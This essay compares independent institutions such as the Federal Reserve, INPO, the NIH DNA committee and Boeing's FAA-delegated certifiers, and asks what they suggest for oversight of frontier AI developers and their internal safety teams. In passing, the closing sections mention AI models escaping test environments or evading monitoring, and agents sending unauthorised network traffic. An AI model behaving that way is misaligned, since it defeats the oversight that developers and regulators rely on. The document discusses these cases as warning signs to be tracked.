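Germany's Bundesbank was one of the most independent central banks and had an excellent record on inflation. But in the recession of the early 1980s, Germany lost about 3.6% of a year's output for every percentage point by which inflation fell, compared with 1.8% in the United States. The gap was much smaller in the mid-1970s (2.6% against 2.4%), so the comparison is only suggestive. Debelle and Fischer took Germany's larger losses as a sign that a central bank can be too independent.

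Economists distinguish a central bank's goal independence, its freedom to set its own objectives, from its instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to meet them. Under a similar division for AI, a legislature would decide how much danger is acceptable, and experts would judge whether a model exceeds that level. A developer that decides both has goal independence, which the case for protecting its technical knowledge does not justify.

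### The Federal Reserve's bargain with Congress

Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the goals of maximum employment and stable prices. The president appoints its governors to staggered 14-year terms, so a new president cannot quickly replace them all. According to the Federal Reserve, its income comes mainly from interest on government securities, and it gives the Treasury whatever it does not spend. It therefore does not depend on Congress for an annual budget. In return, it publishes minutes of its interest rate meetings and audited accounts, and reports to Congress twice a year on its plans and the economy.

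Congress's auditors can look for waste and fraud at the Fed, but the law effectively prevents them from judging whether an interest rate decision was good, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026). It adds that the economic case for independence is that people who do not face an election can think further ahead, not that experts know better than politicians. Similarly, a shielded expert in Maskin and Tirole's model has no reason to pander.

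The Fed has more control over its goals than the law suggests. Congress never defined "stable prices," and in 2012 the Fed announced that it would aim for 2% inflation. *What is Central Bank Independence?*, from the free-market think tank AIER, argues that this freedom to define success gives the Fed considerable goal independence. An AI law that forbade "unreasonable risk" without defining it would give similar freedom to whoever wrote the tests.

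President Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay while she contests the dismissal. It held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to reply before removing them, but it did not fully define "cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The White House then set up a three-member committee, including Trump's top economic adviser, to consider the allegation. In November Cook refused to attend the committee's December hearing, and her lawyer called the committee a façade, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses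 to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

Another ruling on the same day matters more for AI. The court decided that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies, including the FTC, without giving a reason (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). It exempted the Fed because of the history of the national banks that Congress founded in the republic's early decades. An AI regulator would have no such history, so Congress probably could not give its head the same protection. The exemption may also leave the Fed more exposed. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, said the Fed's independence survives but "is not as robust as it was" (Rugaber, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*).

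### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central bank independence* (Nagel, 2026) reviews three decades of research. An early study of 16 rich countries found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no loss of growth. Another study found the same pattern in advanced economies but not in developing ones, where governments often did not follow the law. When that study measured independence by how often governors lost their jobs, the pattern appeared in developing countries too. Nagel is president of the Bundesbank, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he gives the critics a fair amount of space.

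More recent work follows countries over time. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli used the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from the least independent quarter of countries to the most independent lowers long-run annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) compares 89 countries after their first major reform with countries that had not yet reformed. Inflation varied about a quarter less five to nine years after a reform, and the result held in seven variations of the method. However, countries choose when to reform, often after a period of high inflation that might have ended anyway, and the comparison only partly corrects for this.

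The economist Adam Posen raised a related objection in the 1990s. He argued that a country whose banks and voters hate inflation may both make its central bank independent and keep inflation low, without the first causing the second. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, tried to account for many such influences and found no strong support for the claim that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. One of them worked at the Swiss National Bank, so the finding did not favor his employer. Nagel also cites two studies that separated rich and poor countries, one of which found an effect only in the poor countries and the other only in the rich ones.

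Central bank independence probably helps control inflation, though how much varies greatly between countries, and a law alone does not make a bank independent. Nagel cites research that found politicians made more partisan appointments to central banks even as the banks' legal independence grew, and that these appointments weakened the effect of independence on inflation. A company's safety committee can likewise be formally independent but not independent in practice.

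### Science funding and Truman's veto

American scientists wanted similar protection after the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed much of the country's wartime research, proposed in 1945 that a new foundation pay for basic research and let scientists choose the subjects. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted public money to serve public needs. He favoured a director appointed by the president, more money for states with few research universities, and public ownership of the resulting patents.

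In 1947 Congress passed a bill closer to Bush's plan. The president would appoint 24 part-time members, who would elect a committee to choose the director. President Truman supported federal funding of science but vetoed the bill because it would have put the proposed foundation beyond the control of elected officials. A compromise in 1950 created the National Science Foundation. The president appoints its director and 24-member board, Congress decides its budget, and outside scientists review individual proposals.

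The foundation has paid for a great deal of successful research, including some of the work at Stanford that led to Google. But the five-year dispute hurt both sides. While it lasted, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funders of academic physics, which gave military officials more influence over research than Bush or Kilgore had intended.

Truman's solution also left individual projects exposed to politics. In 2025 the foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities, including research on misinformation, although each had passed expert review. Judge Rita Lin ordered it to restore some of them. An elected government is entitled to change the broad aims of public research, but when it cancels individual projects that experts have approved, it is also deciding how to pursue those aims.

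### Asilomar and the federal DNA committee

Molecular biologists at first restrained their own research. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

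The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, issued binding guidelines in 1976 on the advice of a new committee. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding. Scientists dominated the committee at first, but in 1978 the government enlarged it and added more outsiders. The committee relaxed many of the rules as researchers gained experience, and the research has caused no known epidemic. That may be because the precautions worked or because the biologists had overestimated the danger.

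The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though many followed them voluntarily. The committee also depended on researchers to report problems. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial that used a modified virus. When the NIH asked about other trials with the same kind of virus, it learned that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

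The biologists who paused in 1974 had no product to sell and mostly depended on public grants. Frontier developers have investors and customers, and a government cannot restrain them by threatening to withdraw research grants. The episode is good evidence that experts can recognise a danger early and voluntarily stop for some months, but weaker evidence that companies would stop for long.

### How nuclear companies inspect each other

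American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant and rates it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. A poor rating embarrasses chief executives in front of their peers and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

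Nuclear power companies have good reason to inspect each other strictly. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law can make every reactor owner contribute more than $150 million towards the damage from a major accident at any plant. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much.

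The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, cannot close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, its peer pressure worked much better once the federal regulator had shown that it would act. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the regulator shut it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the two top executives soon left.

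The worst problem INPO missed was at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had built up over years without INPO or the regulator recognising it. Because INPO's reports are secret, outsiders could not notice a warning that the inspectors had underrated.

A similar body for AI would have to overcome competition between developers. Most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they risked little by showing an inspector from another company how a control room worked. A frontier developer that admitted such an inspector would be showing a rival how it trains its models.

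### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

Banks also started by supervising each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. Legislation later replaced this system. Modern supervisors can work inside a bank, are paid by the state or through a levy, and have powers that range from sending a letter to withdrawing the bank's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that supervisors use the mild powers a thousand times as often as the most severe, and they would give AI developers an outside supervisor of this kind.

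Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, had most of these advantages. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 inspections at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 matters that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It opened enforcement proceedings, reprimanded the bank and told it to hold more capital, but never used its strongest powers. In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the government arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy the bank over a weekend. FINMA later asked for more powers, including the power to fine banks.

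FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, knew that Credit Suisse was badly run. But closing a bank of that size could have damaged the whole financial system, so the bank had less reason to fear closure. American supervisors had also identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, the same month as Credit Suisse, with 31 official warnings outstanding. They had the information and the legal powers but acted too slowly.

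Financial stability and AI safety are both harder to define as goals than the aim of monetary policy. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017), Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, still called accountability the "very bedrock" of independence, but noted that governments had left the goal of financial stability vague. People can agree that 2008 was a disaster without agreeing on what a stable financial system looks like in an ordinary year, which makes it hard to tell whether a supervisor has met the goal.

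### Aircraft certification at Boeing

Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble aviation's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees certify much of a new aircraft's design on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough engineers to do all the work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role in the late 2010s, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing chose these employees, paid them and could dismiss them.

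Under this system, no major US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. But in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Faulty readings triggered it in two crashes abroad, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

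Congress kept the system but changed it in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. The system is the closest precedent for safety staff inside an AI developer, because the employees worked for the company but had a duty to the public. They had the necessary knowledge but too little protection from managers who wanted the aircraft finished.

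### The six institutions side by side

The table gives the Boeing arrangement as it stood before the 2020 law, and uses FINMA for bank supervision.

| | Who sets the aim | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal Reserve** | Congress | President and Senate | The Fed, from its own income | President, for cause | Public sees data and minutes | Congress, by changing the law |
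| **National Science Foundation** | Congress and president | President, with the Senate for the director | Congress | President | Reviewers see proposals; public sees results | The foundation, by ending a grant |
| **DNA committee** | Biologists, then the NIH | Health officials | Government | Health officials | Committee, mostly in open meetings | The NIH, by withdrawing money |
| **INPO** | Member companies, above the legal minimum | Industry board | Member companies | Industry board | Inspectors and companies, partly the regulator | Only the federal regulator |
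| **Bank supervision** | Legislators | Government | Levy on banks | Government | Supervisors, in confidence | The supervisor, by withdrawing a licence |
| **Boeing's certifiers** | Congress and FAA | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, and the FAA when told | FAA |

Boeing's certifiers are the only people in the table whose appointment, pay and dismissal all depended on a single company under review. INPO depends on its members too, but no single member can dismiss its inspectors. The Credit Suisse case shows the risk of relying on the last column alone, because a supervisor may be unwilling to use a power that would do a lot of damage.

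The experts at all of these institutions have to answer to somebody. The Fed gives its experts the most protection and also publishes the most about individual decisions. INPO has survived for decades with much less openness, but a public regulator also oversees the nuclear industry.

### Protected safety teams inside developers

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) applies the model of independent agencies to the developers' own staff. Caputo argues that a board that can overrule the chief executive is necessary but not sufficient, because the board relies on what employees tell it. At OpenAI, one team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to pass a concern to the company's leaders and the board, so the board might never hear of a concern the group dismissed. The chief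 executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the company's safety framework did not protect them from removal.

Caputo proposes three changes:

- the board would have to approve appointments to the safety teams
- the company could not freely remove their members
- a separate fund, which did not depend on the company's growth, would pay for their work

The fund would be affordable. If a team cost $100 million a year and the fund paid out 4% of its value annually, the fund would need to hold $2.5 billion, about 2% of the money Anthropic had after its listing. Neither the fund nor the team should hold the developer's shares, because a delayed release could then still reduce their wealth.

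Caputo named the FTC and the Fed as models, but the Supreme Court has since removed the job protection of the FTC's leaders. The ruling concerned the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a company from giving its own staff secure contracts. A developer can therefore probably offer its safety team more job security than Congress can offer the head of an AI regulator. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its safety policy, unless someone outside the company can enforce the contracts.

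The Boeing case suggests that the team should also be able to go directly to a regulator, because a board may share the managers' wish to finish on time. It also suggests that the team should have its own access to the company's systems, since job security is little help if the team never learns of a warning sign, such as the agents' unauthorised traffic at OpenAI.

Truman's objection also applies. If the team decided how much risk the public should accept, a few unelected employees would have goal independence. The board, or preferably a legislature, could set the limit instead, and the team could then choose the tests and say whether a model had passed.

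Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow decisions down and divert money from useful products. He thinks outside regulation would still be necessary, and that even strong internal institutions might fail, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. His proposal would make bad news harder to suppress, but it leaves the final decision with the company's leaders and board, who might not act on it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

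Inflation figures come out every month, so the public soon learns whether a central bank is missing its target. Catastrophes are too rare for the public to judge AI developers the same way. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a careful developer has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with about 99% for the careful one, so the public could learn very little from a clean decade about which kind of developer it was dealing with. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

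Near misses are more common than accidents, which is why the nuclear industry counts unplanned shutdowns. AI developers could count cases in which a model escaped its test environment or evaded monitoring. But a company that searches harder will find more cases, so a rising count could mean more danger or better detection. The AI industry has not even agreed on how to measure capability, as Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's proposal showed.

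Frontier AI also has very few developers, so one refusal could make a mutual inspection scheme almost useless. INPO, by contrast, can compare dozens of plants that do roughly the same thing, and its members can outvote one bad operator. A regulator might also hesitate to close a company whose models run hospitals, banks and parts of the government, as FINMA may have hesitated over Credit Suisse. Smaller penalties, such as a limit on new customers or on the size of the next training run, would be easier to use and therefore more believable.

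AI developers also release new models every few months, whereas Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and the FAA approved it in 2017. At the pace of AI development, a safety team with 14-year terms could soon have outdated skills. Shorter terms would bring in newer knowledge, but staff who expected to look for another job in the industry might be less willing to offend potential employers. A single long term, with pay for a year or two afterwards, might be a reasonable compromise.

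Financial markets may discourage attacks on a central bank's independence but reward pressure on an AI developer's safety team. Nagel describes research by two Bundesbank economists, who found that share prices and the dollar fell when Trump stepped up his public attacks on the Fed. This gave him a reason to stop. A chief executive who pressed a safety team to approve a profitable model would probably do it in private, and the company's shares might rise when the model came out.

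Finally, most of these institutions could learn from their failures. Central banks changed their methods after the inflation of the 1970s, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash. But nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the files needed to run it, and some accidents might leave no chance to improve the rules. Explaining such decisions afterwards is too late, so someone outside the developer would have to examine the evidence beforehand and have the power to block them. That would limit the developer's autonomy more than reporting to a legislature twice a year limits a central bank's.
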